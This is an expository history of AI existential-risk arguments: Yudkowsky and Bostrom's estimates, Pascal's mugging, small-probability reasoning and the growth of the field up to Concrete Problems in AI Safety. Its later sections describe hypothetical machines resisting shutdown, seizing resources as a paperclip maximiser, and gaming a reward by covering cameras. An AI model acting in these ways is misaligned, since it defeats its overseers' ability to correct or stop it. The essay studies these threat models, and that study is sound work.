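
### Yudkowsky on AI and on judging risks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to explain why AI posed a risk. He did so in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Bostrom had already referred readers to Yudkowsky's work in 2002 for a fuller analysis of badly programmed superintelligence.

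Yudkowsky argued that people predict what a machine will do by imagining themselves in its place. Human motives came from evolution, but a machine would have only the motives that its design produced, and most possible designs include no concern for people. A machine without that concern could kill people without hating them, because it had another use for the matter in their bodies.

He distinguished two ways in which well-meaning designers could fail. They might choose the wrong goal and build a machine that pursues it, or they might choose a good goal but build a machine that has learned something else. To illustrate the second, he told a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It passed every test, but someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network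 had learned to recognise the weather instead. With a very capable machine, the designers might discover such an error only when it was too late to correct.

Yudkowsky also warned that AI progress might speed up abruptly. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, where each splitting atom caused on average 1.0006 others to split. The reaction kept growing because that average was above one, and it would have died out if the average had been slightly below. If each improvement an AI made to itself led to slightly more than one further improvement, its ability might grow in the same way. The comparison makes Good's intelligence explosion easier to picture. However, physicists could measure the average for uranium, while nobody has shown that intelligence has a similar threshold.

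A companion chapter, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, reviewed psychological research on how people misjudge danger. In one experiment, people were asked how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of oil. Three groups, told that 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds were at risk, offered an average of $80, $78 and $88. People may likewise barely notice the difference between a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills everyone. Yudkowsky added, in a passage that Bostrom later quoted, that extinction seems to put people in a different frame of mind, so that someone who would never hurt a child may wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive.

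Other biases make people overestimate a risk. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters in 1982 how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Forecasters gave a higher probability when the question also included a Soviet invasion of Poland, although two events together can never be more likely than either one alone. A detailed story about an AI takeover could mislead readers in the same way. Bostrom had suspected in *Existential Risks* that a bias towards good stories would make people expect heroic wars against machines and neglect sudden extinction, which makes a poor story.

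This research gives people reason to distrust their first reactions, including the reaction that the subject is silly. It can't show whether a particular estimate of AI risk is too high or too low, because some biases raise estimates and others lower them.

### The calculation of 2013

Bostrom returned to the expected-value calculation in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a year before his book *Superintelligence* brought the danger from AI to a wide audience. The paper covers existential risk in general and lists machine intelligence alongside biotechnology and nanotechnology. Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put the total risk this century at 10% to 20%, but he acknowledged that such figures depend heavily on subjective judgement.

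His most cautious estimate of what is at stake leaves out space travel and simulated minds. He supposed that the Earth will remain habitable for another billion years, as Parfit had in his comparison of the two nuclear wars, and that it can sustain at least a billion people. With lives of about 100 years, the number of future lives is

1 billion people × 1 billion years ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶

He then considered a reduction in risk of one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million. The expected number of lives saved is

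10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

That is 100 million lives or, as Bostrom put it, at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. The same reduction would have saved 70 lives in expectation among the roughly 7 billion people alive in 2013.

Bostrom's larger estimates count people on other planets and simulated minds, which run on computers. The figures he used for habitable planets imply about 10¹⁹ stars within reach, of which one in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. For simulated minds, he again used 10²⁵ minds per star and assumed that stars last 5 billion years on average.

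| What the estimate includes | Future lives of 100 years | Expected lives saved by a one-in-100-million reduction |
|---|---|---|
| People on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ |
| People on many planets | 10³² | 10²⁴ |
| Minds that run on computers | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ |

To allow for error in the last row, Bostrom gave it only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ lives in expectation. He multiplied this by a reduction in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, and stated the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more. The slip doesn't affect his point, which is a sign of how far these numbers are from any that people normally use to make decisions.

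One might therefore argue, he wrote, that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than the certainty of saving a billion lives. Saving a billion people would also change the risk of extinction slightly, for better or worse, and he thought this side effect would almost certainly matter more than the billion lives. If so, nobody could tell whether an ordinary good deed was good on balance without knowing its effect on that risk. He conceded in a footnote that theories which add up value in this way have unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances.

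His practical advice was much milder. He suggested that the most cost-effective step might be to fund research into a wide range of existential risks and ways to reduce them, which even a reader unpersuaded by the figure of 10⁵² lives could support. He also warned that governments might use speculative dangers to excuse aggression or restrict civil liberties, and could increase the total risk by doing so.

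### What the result assumes

Bostrom assumed that value adds up across people, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. Some people think that extra lives add less and less value once there are very many. If each tenfold increase in population adds the same amount of value, a future of 10¹⁶ lives is only 1.6 times as good as a future of 10¹⁰. Bostrom had replied in 2003 that his argument needs only one significant part of what matters to add up. But this reply works only if we give real weight to that part, which these people dispute.

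Bostrom also assumed that a life has the same value whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. Utilitarians commonly agree that a person's date of birth is morally irrelevant, but economists routinely discount future benefits, and even a low rate removes almost all of the estimated value. At 1% a year, a billion years of steady population is worth as much as 100 undiscounted years. On his cautious estimate, the one-in-100-million reduction in risk then saves the equivalent of 10 lives instead of 100 million.

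The calculation also requires the reduction in risk to last. If humanity survives one catastrophe but another wipes it out a century later, it gains a century rather than a billion years. The 2006 Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. If that chance never fell, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years, or 10 billion lives at Bostrom's population of a billion. Lowering the risk once, by one in 100 million, would save 100 lives in expectation. Thorstad has since argued in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated.

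Bostrom gave reasons to expect the danger to pass. A civilisation spread over many space colonies could survive a disaster on any one planet, would have few dangerous technologies left to discover, and could take advice from superintelligent machines. These are reasonable grounds for hope in the futures with 10³² or 10⁵² lives. They apply less well to the cautious figure of 10¹⁶, which assumes that everyone stays on one planet, where a single disaster at any time in a billion years could kill them all.

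## Pascal's mugging and the reliability of tiny estimates, 2007 to 2023

In Bostrom's 2013 calculation, an enormous future outweighs almost any doubt about whether an action will help. In 2007, Yudkowsky had described a case in which the same reasoning seems plainly wrong.

### The mugger's offer

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion layers high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

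The stranger is almost certainly lying, but that may not be enough to justify ignoring the threat. A formal version of Occam's razor halves a claim's probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe it, so twenty extra digits make the claim about a million times less probable. But a very short description can specify a gigantic number, so the number of lives at stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. A person would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to maximize expected value would let such threats override everything else. He admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

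*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retold the story as a dialogue, with smaller numbers and a promise instead of the threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal many times over if he hands over his wallet. Pascal defends himself well at first. He puts the chance that a stranger would keep such a promise at 1 in 1,000, and when the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents, Pascal replies that he thinks so large a repayment is much less likely.

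The mugger then claims that he can grant any finite amount of happiness, and asks how likely he is to deliver on *any* promise he might make that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), which fixes the probability before he has heard the reward. His money is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days, so the expected gain is

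10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 days

and Pascal hands over the wallet. He has to, because he maximises expected value and counts every extra happy day as equally good, without limit.

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should wager on God because the reward would be infinite. Infinite values make expected-value calculations unworkable, as they do in Schell's argument about nuclear war. Critics also replied that some other god might reward unbelievers, which would put an infinite value on both sides of the wager. Bostrom's mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite", so his victim, a fictional Pascal, cannot dismiss the offer as another paradox of infinity.

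### A ceiling on value

Pascal could deny that value grows without limit. Suppose no outcome can be worth more than a trillion happy days were on his old scale. The mugger's promise is then worth at most 10¹² × 10⁻¹⁶ happy days, or about nine seconds of happiness, so Pascal keeps his money.

The ceiling has to be low enough, though, because with a ceiling of 10¹⁷ days the offer is still worth 10 days. Close to the ceiling, improvements also count for almost nothing, however many people they benefit. Someone who accepts a ceiling must at some point refuse a one in 10,000 risk to a large and happy population, even if the gamble would almost certainly make that population a trillion times larger. Many people who think each life matters equally would find that hard to accept.

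In the debate over existential risk, a ceiling on value would mainly weaken the astronomical-stakes argument. Most of Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives might add very little value, but the deaths of 8 billion people could still count almost in full.

### Suspicion that grows with the promise

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability should fall as the number of lives rises. Yudkowsky explained the reasoning in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). If one decision determines the fate of *N* people, very few of them can be the one who makes it. Before looking at any evidence, a person should give herself no more than roughly a 1 in *N* chance of being in that position. Multiplying *N* lives by 1/*N* gives about one life, whatever *N* is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

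Yudkowsky then imagined the mugger promising to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) and tearing a burning hole in the sky to prove his powers. A person who initially gave his claim a probability of one in a googolplex would still have to disbelieve him, because no evidence a human brain can take in is strong enough to overcome an initial probability that low. She would also have to reject a simple, well-confirmed theory of physics if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

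She might still pay, even though she remains almost certain that the mugger is lying. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when he is honest, the expected benefit of paying rises from about one life to a billion. Yudkowsky found this suspiciously clever but knew of no better rule.

Hanson's penalty does not eliminate astronomical stakes. Yudkowsky put the future within humanity's reach at very roughly 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and the prior chance of being one of the roughly 100 billion people on whom it depends at around 10⁻⁶⁸. He thought that finding oneself on Earth is strong enough evidence to overcome those odds, unless most such experiences happen in simulations. The penalty also treats a person's place in the world as a random draw, as Leslie's doomsday argument does, so anyone who doubts that step in Leslie's argument has the same reason to doubt the penalty.

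Other falling probabilities are harder to justify. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue and let Pascal set the probability of receiving *x* days of bliss at

1 ÷ (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

However large *x* is, the promise is worth less than a millionth of a day. The mugger then says his boss has arranged for 2ˣ colleagues to silently make the same promise, which leaves Pascal's expected gain without a limit. Pascal can choose a steeper formula, but his only reason for doing so is that he has already decided to keep his wallet, and the mugger reasonably calls this ad hoc.

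*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* points out that a sceptic about large effects can nevertheless dismiss the claim that nobody can rule out a catastrophe. She still has to answer someone who offers a good reason to believe in a particular small chance.

### Weak evidence for large claims

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was concerned mainly with donors. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he complained that people ranked charities by rough estimates without asking how good the evidence was. Some told him that "any imaginable probability of success" was enough to make charities working to prevent extinction the best.

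Karnofsky compared a restaurant that has three five-star reviews with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by in effect giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. By that method, the first restaurant scores 3.97 and the second 4.70.

He treated the mugger in the same way. Suppose that experience has taught someone to expect the value of her actions to follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody now claims that an action is worth *X*, on evidence so poor that the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of *X* as well. Bayes's rule weights each figure by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation), which gives

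(0 × 1 + *X* × 1/*X*²) ÷ (1 + 1/*X*²) = *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1)

The mugger's offer is worth less the more he promises. A claim of 10 is reduced to about 0.1, and a claim of a million is reduced to about one millionth.

This result depends on the error growing in proportion to the claim. If better evidence kept the error at 1, the adjusted value would be *X*/2, which is still large for large claims. The result also depends on the bell curve, which makes an action ten standard deviations above average practically impossible. The bell curve is a doubtful assumption because a few real actions, such as the campaign that eradicated smallpox, have done far more good than most.

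Karnofsky allowed that the logarithm of the value might follow the bell curve instead. If the prior and the estimate are equally uncertain on that scale, a claim of a million times the typical value shrinks to a median estimate of a thousand times. Large claims are therefore heavily discounted but still count for more than small ones.

Karnofsky said he trusted his intuitions more than his formula. When *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* challenged him in 2013, he agreed with its title's claim. He objected only to charities that rely on the size of the stakes without giving a strong argument that they can make a difference.

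### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan favour a version of the many-gods reply to Pascal's wager. In their dialogue, a stranger asks what might happen if Pascal refuses to hand over his wallet. Another visitor from the mugger's dimension might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's story, so the two possibilities cancel and only the value of his wallet is left to consider.

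The mugger's request is even some evidence against his claim, because a being with such powers would have little need to ask for money. Hiller and Hasan do not ignore small probabilities in general. Driving a car has a slight chance of making climate change worse and a slight chance of making it better, but the first is more likely, so the two don't cancel and the driver should take the difference into account.

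Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of reply because it requires the possibilities to cancel perfectly. When 3^^^^3 lives are at stake, the slightest imbalance outweighs everything else a person cares about. If the imbalance favoured refusing, Pascal would keep his wallet, but for the sake of imaginary rewards from other dimensions. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no grounds to think that either choice has the greater expected value. That seems right for promises that nothing in his experience supports, but it helps much less if there is even modest evidence about which choice is safer.

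### The mugger reads about existential risk

Dylan Balfour, a philosopher at Edinburgh, wrote a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. In his dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that humanity will die out unless he buys the stranger a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is preparing a plague, and that the brewery also makes the only vaccine but needs another £2 for its electricity bill. He hands the descendant some of the literature on existential risk, including Bostrom's 2013 paper.

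Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance. If it is real, he gives a one in a million chance that the pint will make the difference. Together these come to one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). The mugger takes Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives from the papers, and so the pint saves

10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10 lives in expectation

Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out later anyway, and puts the chance at 99%. That reduces the expected benefit to 0.1 lives. The mugger counts 20,000 days per life and converts this to 200 days, although the correct figure is 2,000, and Pascal buys the pint.

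The mugger then warns Pascal that he will always face such choices. Driving to one shop rather than another might make him collide with a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally silly danger at the other shop, but the mugger replies that the two are unlikely to be equally probable. If so, a maximiser must judge almost everything he does by its effect on the risk of extinction. Bostrom had similarly suggested that the side effects of saving a billion lives might matter more than the lives themselves.

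Balfour's case shows that respectable estimates of the future are enough for a mugging if someone also accepts unlimited expected value and applies it to probabilities as small as one in a quadrillion. But in the ordinary-stakes argument, with 8 billion lives at stake, the £2 pint saves an expected 0.000008 lives, or one life for every £250,000. Good malaria charities can save a life for a few thousand pounds, so even a strict maximiser has better uses for the money.

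The dialogue does not show that real proposals resemble the pint. Pascal made up his probabilities on the spot, and he had no evidence for the plague except a stranger's word. As *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes, people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks, which are a billion times more probable than Pascal's. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the comparison with AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". That answers a doubt about the baseline risk, but the probability that a particular donation makes a difference could still be tiny. Hiller and Hasan would ask whether anyone has a reason to think the donation lowers the risk rather than raises it. They think at least some of Balfour's examples fail this test.

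The journalist Dylan Matthews raised a more practical difficulty. He doubted that anyone understands AI risk well enough to tell a minute reduction from a vastly smaller one. With 10⁵⁴ lives at stake, a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ saves 10³⁴ lives in expectation, while a reduction of 10⁻⁶⁰ saves a millionth of one. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a blog post replying to Matthews, agrees that arguments of this kind are shaky but denies that people concerned about AI depend on them.

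### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Scientists sometimes do calculate very small probabilities, using tested theories. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that these figures can mislead too. Suppose that a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake. Let *X* stand for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. Then

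P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of *X* given *A*. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in that case, the total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

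One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, eight years after Konopinski, Marvin and Teller reported that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

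Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or an exotic form of matter that converts everything it touches. An influential study for an American collider put the risk from exotic matter below 2 in a billion per year, based partly on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions in space. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety.

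The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would not threaten the Earth, so that if one failed another might hold. Such black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would long ago have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. And if black holes could stay neutral and still grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Their study gave no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

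A probability that small has no practical effect on the total risk, because any realistic chance of a mistake is much larger. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk of disaster must then be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster if it is unsound must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

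It seems less bold than they suggest. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, and a disaster would require several further unlikely things to be true of black holes. If someone puts the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a million, the expected loss is 0.65 deaths. The expected loss in the formula depends on that chance, which physicists have little basis for estimating.

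### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman similarly found that a calculation's result can depend on its least understood part. In his 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, he asked how much a society should give up now to have slightly more in a future that climate change might ruin. Under certain assumptions the answer is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

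The theorem assumes a "fat-tailed" probability distribution, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. For example, each further tenfold fall in consumption might be a tenth as likely as the last. On a common assumption about how much people value money, an extra pound is worth 100 times as much after each tenfold fall. Each further fall then adds ten times as much to the pound's expected value as the one before, and the sum grows without limit. Weitzman argued that people should expect fat tails when they have only limited data on how extreme the climate could become. He did not recommend infinite spending, but concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mainly on how the analyst treats the extremes.

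William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*. He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only in limited conditions. The value of an extra pound has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. On the assumption in the example above, someone would give up half of her consumption to remove a one in a trillion chance of falling to a trillionth of it. Nobody behaves like that, and the case closely resembles Pascal's mugging. Limiting how bad an outcome can be makes the answer finite, but the analyst still has to choose the limit without any data from the end of civilisation.

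### Errors in both directions

A mistaken calculation can overstate a risk as well as understate it. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument about colliders, their new limit of 1 in a trillion per year was lower than the old one. Ord and colleagues accept that errors go both ways but point out that a probability can't fall below zero. If the reported probability is one in a billion, nearly any other figure is higher, so allowing for error will usually raise the estimate.

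Doubt about an argument can substantially lower a larger estimate. If someone's argument for a 10% risk from AI has an even chance of being unsound, and she would otherwise put the risk at 0.1%, her overall estimate should be about 5%.

A tiny estimate of the *good* an action will do is different again, because the action could also do harm. Suppose a donor thinks that her gift lowers the risk of extinction by one in a quadrillion. If she is wrong, the gift might lower the risk by much more, or it might raise it, for example by speeding up a dangerous technology. The possibility of error therefore gives her no general reason to expect more benefit.

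A mugger could also use the argument from error, asking how Pascal can be so sure of his own judgement. Yudkowsky replied that people will be wrong about some things they consider nearly impossible, but they can't raise the probability of every strange claim for that reason, because the probabilities of incompatible claims would then add up to more than one. Ord and colleagues say something similar about the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody knows of a plausible way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so.

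## How AI existential risk became an academic subject, 2005 to 2026

When Yudkowsky described the mugger in 2007, he was one of very few people who earned a living by studying how humanity might end. In 2000 he had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity outside the universities. According to Burden and colleagues, he first meant it to build a safe superintelligence. It later turned to studying the dangers, and in 2012 it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Within universities, the work began mainly at Oxford.

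### The Oxford institute and its funders

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a writer and consultant on computing. Martin's gift to the university was then the largest in its history. *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, puts it at more than £70 million and says only a small part went to the institute. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts the funding from Martin's school at £1.3 million for the years to 2012. Sandberg worked at the institute and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

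At first the institute had three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and they could not choose their subjects freely. The European Union was funding research on the ethics of human enhancement, so they did a good deal of that. AI became a main subject almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference on AI, with a talk by Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind. It then hired two researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, to work on technical AI safety.

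Sandberg lists the main sources of money.

| Years | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The same school, for a programme on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2 million |
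| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

Amlin wanted to know whether insurers shared a risk because they relied on the same few catastrophe models, a question that has little to do with AI. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that the physicist Max Tegmark and others set up in 2014, funded its grants mostly from a $10 million donation by Elon Musk. The last grant in the table was about three times what Martin's school, Amlin and the private donors together gave in the Future of Humanity Institute's first eleven years.

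Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, had objected in 2011 to donors who thought that any imaginable chance of preventing extinction was enough to justify a gift. When he made AI a priority in 2016, he argued instead that there was at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution had, and that few others were funding work on the dangers. This answers only part of his earlier objection, because a substantial chance of transformation does not show that a grant to Oxford researchers would make it go better.

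Most of the later money came from people who already thought the danger was serious. They had little reason to fund attempts to show otherwise, so the literature may lean towards alarm. This is a reason to read it carefully, but it doesn't show that any particular argument is wrong. Earlier academic funding had also skewed the work, by keeping the institute focused on human enhancement.

Cambridge gained a similar institute in 2012, when the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Oxford institute's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director. Rees did not expect a singularity, and in *Our Final Century* (2003) he had put Vinge at or beyond the edge of the visionary fringe. But he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, mainly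 because of other dangers such as engineered diseases.

Just before the pandemic, the Oxford institute had about 40 staff. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring, and much of the 2018 grant went unspent. Its biggest team, which worked on how governments and companies should handle AI, left the university in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Two accounts from the institute's side of the dispute blame the faculty. The staff's farewell statement, reprinted in 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*, cites "increasing administrative headwinds" there, and Sandberg adds that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account.

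### Chalmers and his critics

Few academic philosophers had written about the intelligence explosion before David Chalmers, who is best known for his work on consciousness. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he restated I. J. Good's argument in steps that critics could dispute one at a time.

1. There will be AI, meaning machines about as intelligent as people.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, meaning machines more intelligent than the cleverest person.
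3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, meaning machines as far above the cleverest person as people are above mice.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Each premise holds only if there is no interruption, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

The third premise repeats the weakest step in Good's argument, and Chalmers saw that it needs support. It depends on how much a gain in intelligence improves a machine's ability to design its successor. If each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent, intelligence doubles about every seven generations. If each gain is only half the size of the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers thought the first pattern more plausible, but nobody had measurements that could settle the question.

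Chalmers also gave a version of the small-probability argument, but used it only to call for thought. If there is "even a small chance" of an intelligence explosion, he wrote, people would do well to think about what forms it might take and whether they can influence it. As in Good's 1970 paper, the small chance is the chance of the explosion itself, and the stakes include its benefits.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper, printed more than two dozen replies in 2012. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pressed the point about shrinking gains. Robin Hanson argued that conflict between people and their machine successors would resemble conflict between generations, which people manage without trying to control everything their descendants want. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined one of Chalmers's reasons for the first premise, that evolution produced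 human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. They pointed out that anyone considering this argument must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, even if it failed on a trillion others. Evolution's success on Earth is therefore weaker evidence for the premise than it seems, for the same reason that the Earth's survival is weak evidence about the safety of particle colliders.

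Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for dealing with the risk in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014), published in the physics journal *Physica Scripta*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They sorted the proposals into actions society could take, such as regulating or abandoning research; ways of constraining a machine from outside, such as keeping it off the internet; and ways of designing it with goals that would not lead it to do harm. They also noted that most of the debate was taking place in blogs, books and commentaries without peer review.

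### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which grew out of his chapter, appeared in 2014. Much of it collected arguments that he, Yudkowsky and others had already published. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, is that a machine could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. If the thesis is right, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily work out for itself that it should be kind.

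Bostrom combined this with instrumental convergence, the thesis that resources and power are useful for almost any goal. In his best-known example, a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it, because stopping would mean fewer paperclips.

Telling the machine to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down may not solve the problem. Burden and colleagues explain that the machine can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, so if it maximises the probability of success, it will go on counting. It might convert the planet into counting equipment for ever smaller gains in certainty. This is close to the behaviour that made Bostrom's Pascal look foolish. The machine has no other goal to weigh against these gains, so it will pursue even the tiniest increase in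 probability.

An off switch is also hard to design. Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked how much a machine of this kind should value being switched off. If it values being switched off less than carrying on, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and if it values being switched off more, it has a reason to make them press it. If the two values are exactly equal, the machine will gamble, because whenever a gamble goes badly it can get itself switched off and lose nothing.

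All these arguments assume that a very capable machine would behave like an expected-value maximiser. Burden and colleagues point out that people, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not. If future machines were similarly inconsistent, the paperclip story would be a poor guide to them, although they could still be dangerous in other ways.

Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and the publicity may have helped bring in the money that followed. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* that other scholars have cited the book more often than any of the founding texts on existential risk, including Bostrom's own 2002 paper.

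### Machine-learning researchers join in

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. It then published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed, including leading figures in machine learning. The letter referred to gaining AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls, and did not mention extinction. A longer document that came with it covered law, employment and software verification as well as the long-term control of intelligent machines. The signatures therefore show that the research had become respectable, but not how many signatories feared a catastrophe.

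Many practitioners still doubted that there was any science in the subject. Sandberg says that the Oxford institute's staff began to publish at AI conferences partly to answer them. Stuart Armstrong, for example, worked with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on agents that don't learn to avoid interruption when people interrupt them. In a 2016 paper, they showed that some standard learning methods already produce such agents and that others need only a small change to do so.

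In June 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The lead author was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He and his colleagues described five ways a learning system might do harm by accident, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot.

- It may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
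- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may learn to cover its cameras.
- Its owner cannot check every decision, so it must learn from occasional feedback which objects to throw away.
- While trying out new methods, it may push a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Habits that were safe in the factory where it learned them may be dangerous in an office.

Two of these are old problems. The covered cameras illustrate Wiener's problem of a badly chosen score, and the robot in the office makes the same kind of mistake as the tank-spotting network in Yudkowsky's story. But Amodei and his colleagues deliberately wrote about existing methods rather than superintelligence, so that anyone with an ordinary computer could test a solution. This supported the claim that people can do something now, which the small-probability argument depends on. But a robot that breaks vases is very different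 from a machine that nobody can stop, so they did much less to establish how likely a catastrophe is.

### The public argument of 2014 to 2016

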